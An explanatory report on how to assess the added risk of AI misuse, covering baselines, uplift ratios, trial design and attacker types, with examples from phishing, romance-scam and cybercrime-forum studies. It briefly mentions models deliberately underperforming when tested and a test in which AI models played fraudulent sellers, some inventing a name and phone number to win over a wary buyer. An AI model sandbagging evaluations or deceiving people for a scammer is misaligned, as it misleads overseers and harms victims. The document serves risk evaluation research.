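# Which Costs to Count When Assessing the Added Risk of AI Misuse

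## What a marginal-risk assessment compares

A marginal-risk assessment estimates how much an AI system adds to the harm that people could already do without it. AI companies use these assessments when deciding whether to release a model and how strictly to guard it, and researchers use them when debating which models the public should be free to download. The harms range from fraud to cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each harm, the assessor compares what an attacker could do with the system to what the same attacker could do without it.

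Email fraud is a convenient example because researchers have run the comparison on real people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 101 people to receive one of four kinds of scam email. The participants, recruited around universities, had signed up for marketing emails and learned the true purpose afterwards. Of the people who got ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who got emails written by human experts. The click rate was also 54% for an AI tool that looked up each target online and wrote the message by itself, and 56% for the same tool when a person stepped in.

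At these rates, a fraudster who sends 1,000 emails with the AI tool gets about 540 clicks. That total is the *absolute risk*, including clicks the fraudster would have got without the AI. (Risk also depends on how many clicks end in a loss and how large the loss is, but this example counts only clicks.) The *baseline* is the situation the assessor compares with, including the tools and help people have there. If the baseline is ordinary spam, the fraudster would have got 120 clicks anyway, and the *marginal risk* is the other 420. If the baseline is a fraudster who already writes like an expert, the marginal risk is zero. *Uplift* is the improvement in what a person or group can do when given the AI system; here, the click rate is 4.5 times that of ordinary spam. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the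 word presumes an improvement, which the evidence does not always support.

So the same experiment supports both "the AI more than quadruples the fraudster's success" and "the AI adds nothing". The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because each group had only about 25 people, so the true gap between the AI and the experts could be some 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message. Click rates also don't measure the fraudster's costs. Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI makes this kind of fraud up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large, so a fraudster who gains no clicks from the AI may still make much more money.

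In longer scams, the AI may do better than the people it replaces. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance scams, in which workers befriend a victim over weeks and then steer them to a fake investment. In the experiment, 22 participants chatted for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI posing as human. Participants complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's. The sample is small, and doing a favour in an experiment is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger. But a human is a realistic baseline, since these scams already run on human labour.

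### The 2024 framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing marginal risk that later writers on AI risk still cite. The paper concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer publishes the parameters, it cannot recall them or monitor their use, and users can train the safeguards away. People disagreed about how much danger this adds compared with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, and with older technology such as web search.

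The procedure has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse. One of these, Hazell's 2023 study of AI-written scam emails, illustrates what each step requires.

| Step | What the assessor has to establish | What Hazell's study offered |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who attacks, with what resources, and how | A clear account: low-skill fraudsters who plan the campaign and leave the writing to a model |
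| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open-weight models | Examples of successful scams, but no estimate of the harm to society |
| Existing defences | What already stops such attacks, and how well | A brief discussion, with little on how well email services and operating systems block scams |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What the models add, given that risk and those defences | Nothing on whether the emails would get past the defences |
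| Ease of defence | Whether new or adapted defences could absorb the addition | Some proposals, but no analysis of whether anyone needs them |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the result depends on | No explicit treatment, for instance of whether writing scam emails was already cheap |

The steps on defences are easy to skip and can change the answer. When Heiding and colleagues first tested their ordinary spam, many email programs blocked it, so they softened the text until it got through. Their 12% figure therefore applies only to spam altered to pass the filters. Unaltered spam would presumably do worse, so the AI tool's advantage over it would be larger than the published figures suggest.

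Kapoor and colleagues found six of the seven studies incomplete. They said the studies were not necessarily wrong, but did not establish on their own that open-weight models had increased the risk to society. The studies also did not rule out an increase. The team itself applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. It judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. It judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open-weight image models let non-experts make pictures of a specific person and run on a phone or laptop, and people had already used them to do harm.

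Both judgements date from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open-weight model. The one on software flaws also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and it should not be applied to the models of 2026. More broadly, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

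"Marginal" in this literature means "added", though some readers of the framework took it to mean "small" and the authors had to correct them. The added risk can be large, as with the faked images, or close to zero even when the absolute risk is enormous. Gressel and colleagues report that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. If a new chatbot added nothing to that sum, its marginal risk for this crime would be zero, even though the laundering would continue at the same scale.

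The framework also isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### What assessors measure, and why they compare

Assessments express the difference in one or more of six measures. Four are inputs an attacker needs, namely money, time, skill, and access to things like materials, equipment, accounts or a model without safeguards. The other two describe the results. Scale is how many people an attack reaches, and quality is how well each attempt works.

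The measures can give different results for the same crime. In the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues investigated through interviews with 145 insiders, a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200, and scripts let recruits start with no experience. Labour was the main expense. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but contact victims and build trust. An AI system that made the fake website free would save this business almost nothing, while one that took over the conversations would remove most of its need for staff. An assessor who looked only at skill might miss this change, because the work already required so little skill.

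The public presumably cares about the total danger, but assessments compare risks mainly because comparison is more practical. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the absolute risk from a model is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little data to extrapolate from. Researchers can, however, give a task to two groups of people and see which does better. Comparison also has precedents in other fields. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

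The comparison solves only part of the problem, because the assessor still needs to know how likely the attack is without AI. Suppose that yearly chance is *p*, and an AI system multiplies it by *k*. The added chance is then (*k* − 1) × *p*. If *k* is 3, the system adds two chances in a thousand when *p* is one in a thousand, but only two in a million when *p* is one in a million. An experiment can help estimate *k* but not *p*, and the assessor can't calculate the marginal risk without both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts mature safety-critical industries, which judge severity and likelihood against a stable baseline, with AI developers, who compare their models with a variety of things.

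### Kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without the AI system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third condition in which the AI does the task alone. Without that condition, researchers can't tell whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

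Contamination in trials gets worse as AI spreads. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that people in the comparison group may come across AI-written material in ordinary web searches or ask a chatbot at home. If this helps them, the measured uplift is too small.

Small samples are the other problem. One published study that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed had ten people in each condition and found no significant uplift, but a study that small could miss a large effect. They want trials big enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry anyone, and they want researchers who report "no uplift" to show statistically that any effect lies below a stated limit. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues instead that studies of real laboratory work cannot rely on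 traditional statistical significance and should combine their numbers with observation of what participants did. Vaccaro and colleagues' approach is better when participants are easy to recruit. But when each participant needs a laboratory bench and a supervisor, observation may be all the budget allows, and a failure to find uplift should then carry less weight.

Tests of the model alone are far cheaper, and researchers can repeat them for every new version, while a large trial can take months. They include fixed sets of questions and red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from the model. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming usually ends once the harmful text appears, before anyone learns whether a person could use it or could have found the same thing with a search engine. A model may also deliberately underperform when tested. Such tests can show what a model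 can produce, but assessing marginal risk also requires measuring what a person can do with the model and comparing that with a baseline.

Assessments use expert forecasts for quantities that nobody can observe, including *p* in the formula above. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which modellers first estimate each part of a scenario as it would go without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and specialists' judgement, and then estimate what the models add. Unlike a trial, this gives a figure for marginal risk itself, but the figure is only as reliable as the judgements behind it. Experts disagree widely where there are few past cases, as with biological attacks.

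Records of real misuse don't rely on artificial tasks. The FBI counted more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau could confirm that AI played a part in $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, or about 7%. It thinks the AI figures may be too low, since victims often cannot know whether a person or an AI wrote to them. But the figures don't measure how much fraud AI caused, and they may overstate marginal risk because some of those fraudsters would have taken the money without AI.

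### Proxy tasks

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon or rob a stranger, so they use a proxy task, a safe substitute for the harmful one. The clicks in the email experiment were a proxy for theft. In biology, the proxy might be a planning exercise with a harmless substance.

It is hard to know whether uplift on a proxy task predicts uplift on the target task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as the expertise and time they require, and trusting a proxy only where uplift on it correlates well enough with uplift on the target. The threshold in their example is a correlation of 0.25, which would account for only about 6% of the variation in uplift. Calculating the correlation also requires measuring uplift on the target task, which the proxy was meant to avoid. Researchers can check proxies against other harmless tasks, but they still have to assume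 that the results carry over to the dangerous one.

That assumption can matter a lot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two recent trials with novices, people untrained in the task. In one, 57 novices working on computer-based biology tasks were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. In the other, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and AI produced no significant gain on the main outcome but a modest benefit on intermediate steps. The trials differed in more than their setting, so the proxy may not explain the whole gap. Still, an assessor who had read only the first trial would get a very different idea of the danger.

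### The choices in order

An assessor therefore has several decisions to make before any number means much, and the early ones constrain the later ones.

1. Which threat, and from whom? A lone beginner sending emails and a compound with 300 staff call for separate assessments.
2. Which of the six measures? On clicks the AI tool only matched the experts, while on profit it could be far ahead.
3. Whose costs? The beginner saves the effort of learning to write a convincing email. The expert has already made that effort and saves hours.
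4. Which baseline? Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the AI models already available, and find that developers are inconsistent about which they use.
5. What evidence, and which proxy task? A trial, a test of the model, a forecast and a crime record each leave a different part of the comparison to guesswork.
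6. How much harm does the measured difference imply, and how much would be too much? Here the assessor needs the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage when one does.

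## Choosing the measure: money, time, skill, access, scale or quality

An assessor first chooses a threat, then decides which of the six measures to record. Switching measures later is hard. For example, a study that records only hours seldom has enough information to show how the AI changed the attacker's spending or chance of success.

| Measure | What the assessor records | Usual unit | What it catches | What it misses |
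|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Spending per attempt or per success | Dollars | Anything with a market price, including hired help | Things nobody will sell |
| Time | Work put in, or the wait from start to finish | Hours or days | Savings on slow, repetitive work | How good the result is, and what people do with the freed time |
| Skill | How much training a person needs to succeed | Years of training, or success rate at each level | People who could not do the task before | Savings for people who already could |
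| Access | Whether the attacker can get materials, equipment, accounts or an unguarded model | Yes or no, or the price and the wait | Obstacles that knowledge does not remove | How well the attacker uses what they get |
| Scale | People reached or attacks launched | A count per campaign or per week | Weak attacks in large numbers | Damage per attack |
| Quality | How well one attempt works | Success rate or a grader's score | Attacks that become more convincing or reliable | Cheaper or more frequent attempts |

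### The measures in practice

Money is the easiest measure to add up, because it puts labour, equipment and software in one unit. But the total depends on the wage the assessor assumes. Heiding and colleagues estimate that an expert spends 30 minutes on one scam email, while each of the AI tool's emails takes one minute of human time. At the average US wage, the expert's email costs about $17.30 and the AI's 63 cents. At the average Russian wage, the costs are $2.75 and 14 cents. The AI saves about 95% either way, but the saving per email drops from roughly $16.70 to $2.60. Heiding and colleagues left the work of turning a click into a payment out of both calculations, and say their profit estimates are probably too high as a result.

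Time can mean hours of work or days on the calendar. Heiding and colleagues found that each email took 2 minutes 41 seconds when a person checked and corrected the AI's work, against about 34 minutes by hand. That is 92% less time, although they timed the manual work on only four targets. Hours are harder to count when people use AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. In a trial by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, some programmers who used several agents at once struggled to report how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

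Researchers usually measure skill by giving a task to people with different amounts of training and recording how many succeed. Skill at using AI matters too. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. One, from an AI company, expected little uplift in a novice who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use one. A one-day trial with such novices could find no uplift, even though an attacker who took the time to learn would benefit. Practical skill is even harder to measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports results consistent with an improvement, but had too few participants to estimate its size.

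Access often has no natural unit. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether ten AI models would play the seller in a common online scam, in which the seller offers free furniture but asks for the delivery fee in advance. The test covered only the conversation. Squire supplied the payment details and did not try to open real accounts or place real listings. A fraudster would still need payment details, accounts and listings, however easy the conversation becomes.

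Where criminals sell access, the price can serve as the measure. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. In 2023 one seller charged $1 a picture for AI-made fake nudes of real women. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time as a sign of whether safeguards work, since few people would pay for a picture that any chatbot would make for them.

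Scale and money are closely linked. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) gives a simple formula for what a software attack is worth:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

In the formula, profit per victim depends partly on quality, the number of victims is scale, and the last term is money. The formula helps explain why attackers tend to ignore programs with few users. A program with 10,000 users has a thousandth as many potential victims as one with 10 million, but attacking it costs much more than a thousandth as much. If AI cuts the cost, attacks on small programs start to become profitable, so a saving in money increases the number of victims.

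Most trials measure quality, often as a single average, which can hide large differences between targets. In Squire's test, 61% of the 1,200 conversations ended with the buyer paying. An AI model also played the buyer, as one of four characters. When the seller went along with the scam, three of those characters paid 87% to 92% of the time, while the fourth, a guarded buyer who wanted a way to verify the seller's identity, paid 21% of the time. Real people may behave differently from a model told to act guarded, but the gap is a reason to report results separately for easy and difficult targets. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, would also record reliability and ease of use, because a tool that usually fails is of little use to a criminal, even if it occasionally works very well.

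Nobody has shown that any one of the six measures is enough on its own. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated the effect of AI in nine attack scenarios. In these estimates, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase in risk, and none dominated. The method is early and the paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but the estimates don't support the habit of testing quality alone.

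### What an attacker can and cannot buy

Money can buy some of the other inputs. An attacker without skill can hire someone who has it, and an attacker short of time can pay for more workers. In such cases, skill and time can be measured in money, and a large reduction in the skill or time needed may save the attacker very little.

Cybercrime is the clearest case for measuring money rather than skill. Hughes and colleagues describe how sellers of hard-to-use attack tools began to sell customer support, and then the attack itself as a service. Since a beginner can already rent the skill, an AI that supplies it saves them the rental fee. If the service costs $200, a trial could correctly find that novices went from helpless to competent, but the change would be worth only $200 to each of them.

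The forum records fit this account. Hughes and colleagues found that people with little skill got less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts, and that the people who benefited from the tools were mostly skilled already. But their main analysis stops in January 2026. Forum members have since taken up Anthropic's Claude in large numbers for ordinary programming, although newcomers still complain that they can't get useful results. The data also come from the everyday criminal underground, so they provide little evidence about governments or organised crime groups, which may have different shortages.

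Other inputs have no price, or none that the attacker can pay:

- **Secrecy.** Every person an attacker hires might talk to the police. An AI that replaces an accomplice removes that danger, and the accomplice's wage is a poor guide to how much that is worth.
- **Trust.** Squire's conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment, so labour was practically free, and the guarded buyer still usually kept the money. Some models won that buyer over by inventing a name and phone number, but the simulated buyer had no way to ring it. On the forums, fraudsters complain that the flood of automated messages has made targets more suspicious. Some think that contact with a real person has become more valuable.
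- **Hands-on practice.** Money buys lessons and equipment, but a learner still has to repeat a delicate procedure until it works. If the attacker can hire a practised specialist, this obstacle disappears. If secrecy rules that out, it stays.
- **A deadline.** Extra staff help only when the work divides. Somebody who has to finish before an election, or before a bank closes a loophole, may find that no budget is large enough.

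An assessor can convert every input into dollars for a well-connected gang, but not for a loner who trusts nobody. For the loner, it is better to list the unpriced inputs separately and identify the *bottleneck*, the input that limits whether the whole task succeeds.

### Fixed goals and fixed budgets

Any of these measures can take two basic forms. A *fixed-goal measure* compares the lowest cost of reaching a goal *g* without the AI system, *C*₀(*g*), with the lowest cost of reaching it with the system, *C*₁(*g*). The cost can be in dollars, hours or anything else the attacker has to give up.

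saving = 1 − *C*₁(*g*) / *C*₀(*g*)

A *fixed-budget measure* is the result someone can achieve with a set amount of money, time or skill. *R*₀(*b*) is the result achievable with budget *b* without the AI, and *R*₁(*b*) is the result with it.

gain = *R*₁(*b*) / *R*₀(*b*), or the difference *R*₁(*b*) − *R*₀(*b*)

Cost per persuaded voter and a cost score for one stage of a cyberattack are both fixed-goal measures. Most trials use a fixed budget instead. Both groups get the same number of hours, and the researchers compare how well they do. Readers then need to know the budget, but one expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that developers' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week.

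Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms face the same choice, and Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, argue for fixed goals because the cost of reaching a target is a meaningful quantity. A program that reaches the target in half the time is twice as fast, but a solution with twice the score need not be twice as good. The argument carries over well to misuse, where a grader may give one attack plan 80 points and another 40 even though no one believes the first is twice as dangerous. But some people never reach the goal and so have no cost to report, and leaving them out would make the task look easier than it is. A fixed-goal study should therefore report both the share who finished and what it cost them.

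Correct answers about how much AI helps a project can differ widely depending on the measure. In a hypothetical fraud project without AI, one attempt takes 1,000 hours of work at $50 an hour, plus $20,000 in other costs, and has a 5% chance of success. With a free AI tool, an attempt takes 600 hours and has a 6% chance of success, while the other costs stay the same.

| Question | Without AI | With AI | Change |
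|---|---|---|---|
| How many hours does an attempt take? | 1,000 | 600 | 40% fewer |
| How much does an attempt cost? | $70,000 | $50,000 | 29% less |
| How likely is an attempt to succeed? | 5% | 6% | 1.2 times as likely |
| How many successes does $70,000 buy on average? | 0.05 | 0.084 | 1.68 times as many |

All four rows are correct. The first row matters to a fraudster who works alone and has a deadline. At 40 hours a week, the project shrinks from 25 weeks to 15, so the fraudster can now meet a 20-week deadline. The second row matters to someone deciding whether they can afford to try. The saving in money is smaller than the saving in time because AI doesn't reduce the $20,000 in other costs. If those costs were $200,000, the attempt would be only 8% cheaper.

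The intended victim of a single attempt would want to know the figure in the third row, which is also the one a typical trial would report. The fourth row combines the price of an attempt with its chance of success: $70,000 pays for 1.4 attempts at the new price, and 1.4 × 6% is 8.4%. This figure is the most useful one for the police, who have to deal with every fraudster who has money to spend. An assessor who stopped at the third row would miss most of the change.

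The fourth row can also be stated as the cost of a fixed goal. One success used to cost an average of $1.4 million and now costs about $833,000. This 40% reduction is equivalent to the 1.68-fold improvement. If hours rather than dollars are scarce, the gain is larger, because a thousand hours used to produce an average of 0.05 successes and now produces 0.1, twice as many.

These calculations allow fractions of an attempt. A fraudster with only $70,000 can make just one attempt, not 1.4, so they have $20,000 left over and gain only the factor of 1.2. With $350,000, they can make seven attempts instead of five and get the full 1.68. But a fraudster who needs just one success cares about the chance of getting at least one. If the attempts are independent, that chance rises from 23% to 35%, a factor of 1.55.

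Start-up costs widen the gap between small and large budgets. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their email tool took 260 hours to build, worth about $16,120. Assuming Russian wages and their middle estimate of how many clicks lead to a payment, a fraudster would have to target 10,213 people to earn this back. The number is 2,859 on their optimistic assumption and 54,123 on their pessimistic one. The tool would lose money for someone with 1,000 targets but be very profitable for someone with 100,000, so an assessor who reports a gain at one budget should check at least one more.

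### The uplift ratio and its limits

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a single headline number for trials. Their *uplift ratio* is performance with the AI system divided by performance without it:

*U* = (people with AI) / (people alone)

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with AI. The people working without AI still have a search engine and other ordinary tools. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the AI alone. Researchers can then calculate another ratio by dividing the performance of people with AI by that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better.

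Suppose that people alone succeed 20% of the time, the AI alone 50%, and the two together 50%. The uplift ratio, which compares the two together with people alone, is 2.5. The ratio of the two together to the AI alone is 1, so the person added nothing. The attacker therefore doesn't need a capable person for each attempt and can run many at once, a risk that the uplift ratio for one person doesn't measure.

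A ratio has no unit, but it still depends on what was measured. The invented fraud has a ratio of 1.2 for success per attempt, 1.68 for success per dollar and 2 for success per hour. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore overstate the ratio's advantage when they argue that having no unit makes results comparable across tasks and studies. The ratios they collected from published studies run from 0.94 to 2.5, mostly for graded plans and answers, and comparing two of them makes sense only if the graders' points mean the same thing in both studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would partly remedy this by having researchers name each trial's AI system, outcome, population and comparison, so that the measure appears beside the number.

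When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio's denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite result as a warning that the AI has enabled someone to do a task they couldn't do before, and that the case deserves the closest scrutiny. This is *capability uplift*, as opposed to *throughput uplift*, where people who could already do the task do it faster or more often.

The flag is useful but crude, because an AI that lifts success from zero to 1% gets the same infinite ratio as one that lifts it to 90%. A small trial can also record zero by chance. If none of ten unaided people succeed, their true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers should report how high the unaided rate might be before applying the flag.

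Ratios are also limited by how often people succeed without AI. If they already succeed at a task 30% of the time, the ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, even if every attempt with AI succeeds. A rule that applies only at a ratio of 5 or more would never cover that task, although it might be the most dangerous one assessed.

Ratios and differences can rank threats in opposite orders. Suppose AI raises the success rate of one kind of fraud from 1% to 5% and of another from 40% to 60%. The ratios are 5 and 1.5, so the first looks far worse. But over 1,000 attempts at each, the first produces 40 extra successes and the second 200. Marginal risk is a difference, so the second fraud is the bigger problem if the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same for both. If they differ, the comparison depends on expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times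 the damage per success. The ratio is still useful for applying a trial's result to a setting with a different starting rate, if there is reason to think AI multiplies success by a similar amount there. A report that gives both underlying rates lets readers calculate either figure.

Vaccaro and colleagues think that in studies of AI misuse, overlooking a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, which is the error most behavioural researchers try to avoid. They therefore ask for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. They also want researchers who test many outcomes to publish their results both with and without the standard correction for multiple tests, because a strict correction can hide a real risk.

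The size of the trial needed depends on the smallest effect that matters. One example sets this at a ratio of 5. If 5% of people succeed unaided, detecting a rise to 25% takes roughly 80 people in each group. Detecting the rise from 5% to 6% in the hypothetical fraud takes about 13,500 in each group. No laboratory could run a trial that large, and a smaller one would very probably miss the effect. Yet the fraudster would get 1.68 times as much for the same money. When small improvements in quality matter because attempts are cheap, researchers would do better to measure the cost of an attempt directly than to wait for such a trial.

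Vaccaro and colleagues say that researchers should run an *equivalence test* before claiming that an AI makes no difference. The researchers first state which effects are too small to matter, and may make the claim only if the data rule out anything outside that range. Suppose a trial has 25 people in each group, and five succeed without AI and six with it. The ratio of the success rates is 1.2, which is not statistically significant. But the data are consistent with ratios from about 0.4 to 3.4, so the trial can rule out a fivefold uplift but not a threefold one. Reporting "no significant uplift" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean "no uplift".

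Even a large, well-run trial covers only the route it tested. Researchers have to restrict what participants may do, or they could not score the results. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

### When people change what they do

All of these calculations assume that the task stays the same. In practice, people who get a new tool change what they spend their time on. The best research on this is about programmers, but the same arithmetic applies to criminals.

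A May 2026 METR analysis separates three quantities. *Uplift on old tasks* is how much faster people could do the work they did before AI. *Uplift on new tasks* is how much longer the work they do now would take without AI. *Uplift in value* is how much more they achieve overall, once they have changed how they spend their time.

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. Uplift in value lies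 between the two, at a point that depends on how well extra pull requests make up for a lack of extra documents.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), which accompanies the analysis, gives two measures of uplift. The fixed-budget measure is the value people produce with AI divided by the value they produce without it in the same working time. The fixed-goal measure is the least time needed to reach a set value without AI divided by the least time needed with it. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the two measures agree whenever doubling every kind of output doubles the value. The invented fraud example meets that condition if fractional attempts are possible, which is why both measures gave 1.68.

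METR's engineer also meets it. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, or 41%. Reaching the old value of 4 would now take about 5.66 hours instead of eight, which is also a 41% improvement. In a second example, a pull request takes one hour instead of five, and the three quantities differ much more.

| | AI cuts a pull request from 1 hour to 30 minutes | AI cuts a pull request from 5 hours to 1 |
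|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", work that people take on only because AI has reduced the effort involved. Cunningham and Whitfill mention that one of them now builds personal apps that would once have taken months. He had never thought them worth months of effort, so the hours saved greatly exaggerate what he gained. Uplift measured on such new tasks can overstate their value by any amount.

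When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Both figures are self-reported, and people in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. Separately, METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that AI made seven of its own technical staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks where they used it. METR treats this range as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

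Epoch AI, a research group, used AI models to estimate how long the work on OpenAI's Codex programming tool would have taken by hand. It estimated that 8% of individual engineers' workdays in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken over 24 hours. Epoch AI calls its estimates an upper bound because the engineers would have built less, or something different, without AI.

Counts of output need the same caution. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that this would increase research output by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8. The calculation assumes that coding was half the job, that the other half got no faster, and that research output depends on both in the way economists usually model it. Variations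 on the model give 2.3 to 2.9. The figure could fall below 2 if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if much of the code is barely useful.

Measurements of time saved can also understate how much AI helps. In METR's programming trial, participants proposed tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR measured an 18% reduction in time among returning participants and 4% among new ones. It could not rule out zero effect for either group, but thinks both figures are probably too low.

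METR's ordering of the three quantities depends on people knowing where AI helps them and spending their time accordingly. If they use AI for fun or because they misjudge its benefits, the order can reverse. Criminals can also use AI for these reasons. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen many forum members announce a finished AI-assisted project and then complain that they cannot make money from it.

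Criminals have used AI mainly in schemes that already relied on volume, such as spam websites and mass-produced e-books, some of which bring in a few hundred dollars a week. This looks like the criminal version of a Cadillac task. If an assessor measured uplift by the hours a spammer's pages would have taken to write by hand, it would look enormous, even though the spammer might be barely richer. Writing was also not the only obstacle. Hughes and colleagues point to the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to growth for many cybercrime businesses.

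Anyone reporting how much time AI saves attackers therefore needs to state how the tasks were chosen. If attackers already carried out these tasks before AI, the time saved is a reasonable lower bound on what they gain. If attackers chose the tasks because AI makes them easy, it is an upper bound, and possibly a very loose one. The tasks that researchers pick for a trial may not fit either description.

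But even a correct estimate of the attacker's gain can understate the public's loss. Squire points out that a scam worth a few dollars a time is profitable only at scale, which used to require paying people to talk to the victims. Suppose AI makes it profitable to run a delivery-fee scam that nobody ran before because wages would have exceeded the takings. The old-task figure would be zero, since there was no old task, and the fraudster's profit might be modest, but the victims' losses would all be new. For harms of this kind, the assessor should count the additional attacks and what they cost the victims.

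## Deciding whose costs to count

What an AI system saves an attacker depends on who the attacker is. A novice lacks skill, so clear instructions and answers to questions help them most. An expert already knows what to do and gains mainly time. A government weapons programme can hire experts and give them years, so it may gain little from help with skill or time. An assessor who gives one figure for "the attacker" has picked one of these types, perhaps without noticing.

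In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno describes the differences as a ladder. At the top is a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker. The lower rungs are the expertise, money, equipment and helpers the attacker already has. AI adds some rungs, and those still missing are the attacker's remaining distance to harm. A high gate is hard to reach, but its height doesn't indicate how bad the harm would be.

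An explanation of uranium enrichment barely helps an ordinary person build a bomb, because they have no centrifuges or uranium. But in a 2025 paper cited by CSIS, Allison and Herzog argue that AI could help with design and procurement in a state that already has reactors and engineers, and might make a secret programme harder to detect. So even a state with enough skill and time may find it easier to keep its programme secret.

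A drawback of the ladder is that it makes the rungs look interchangeable. An attacker with nine of the ten rungs may be no more dangerous than one with five if the missing tenth is the bottleneck. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to name the bottleneck that the model weakens, and to test novices, experts, organisations and states separately.

### Two more capable people

Suppose there are 100 skilled people and 100,000 novices. An AI system raises the share who can do a harmful task from 10% to 12% among skilled people and from 0.001% to 0.003% among novices. The number who can do it rises from 10 to 12 in the skilled group and from one to three in the novice group. Each group gains two capable people, although the uplift ratio is 1.2 for skilled people and 3 for novices.

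As with the hypothetical fraud, no trial could detect changes this small. To have a 95% chance of detecting them, a trial would need about 1.3 million novices in each group, or about 6,400 skilled people, and only 100 skilled people exist.

The added risk also depends on how many of these people intend harm. Suppose 1% of each group does, which is far too high but keeps the numbers readable. Each group then adds 0.02 expected attackers. If only 0.1% of novices intend harm, they add 0.002, a tenth of what the skilled group adds. If instead the share is 1% for novices and 0.1% for the skilled group, the novices add ten times as much as the skilled group.

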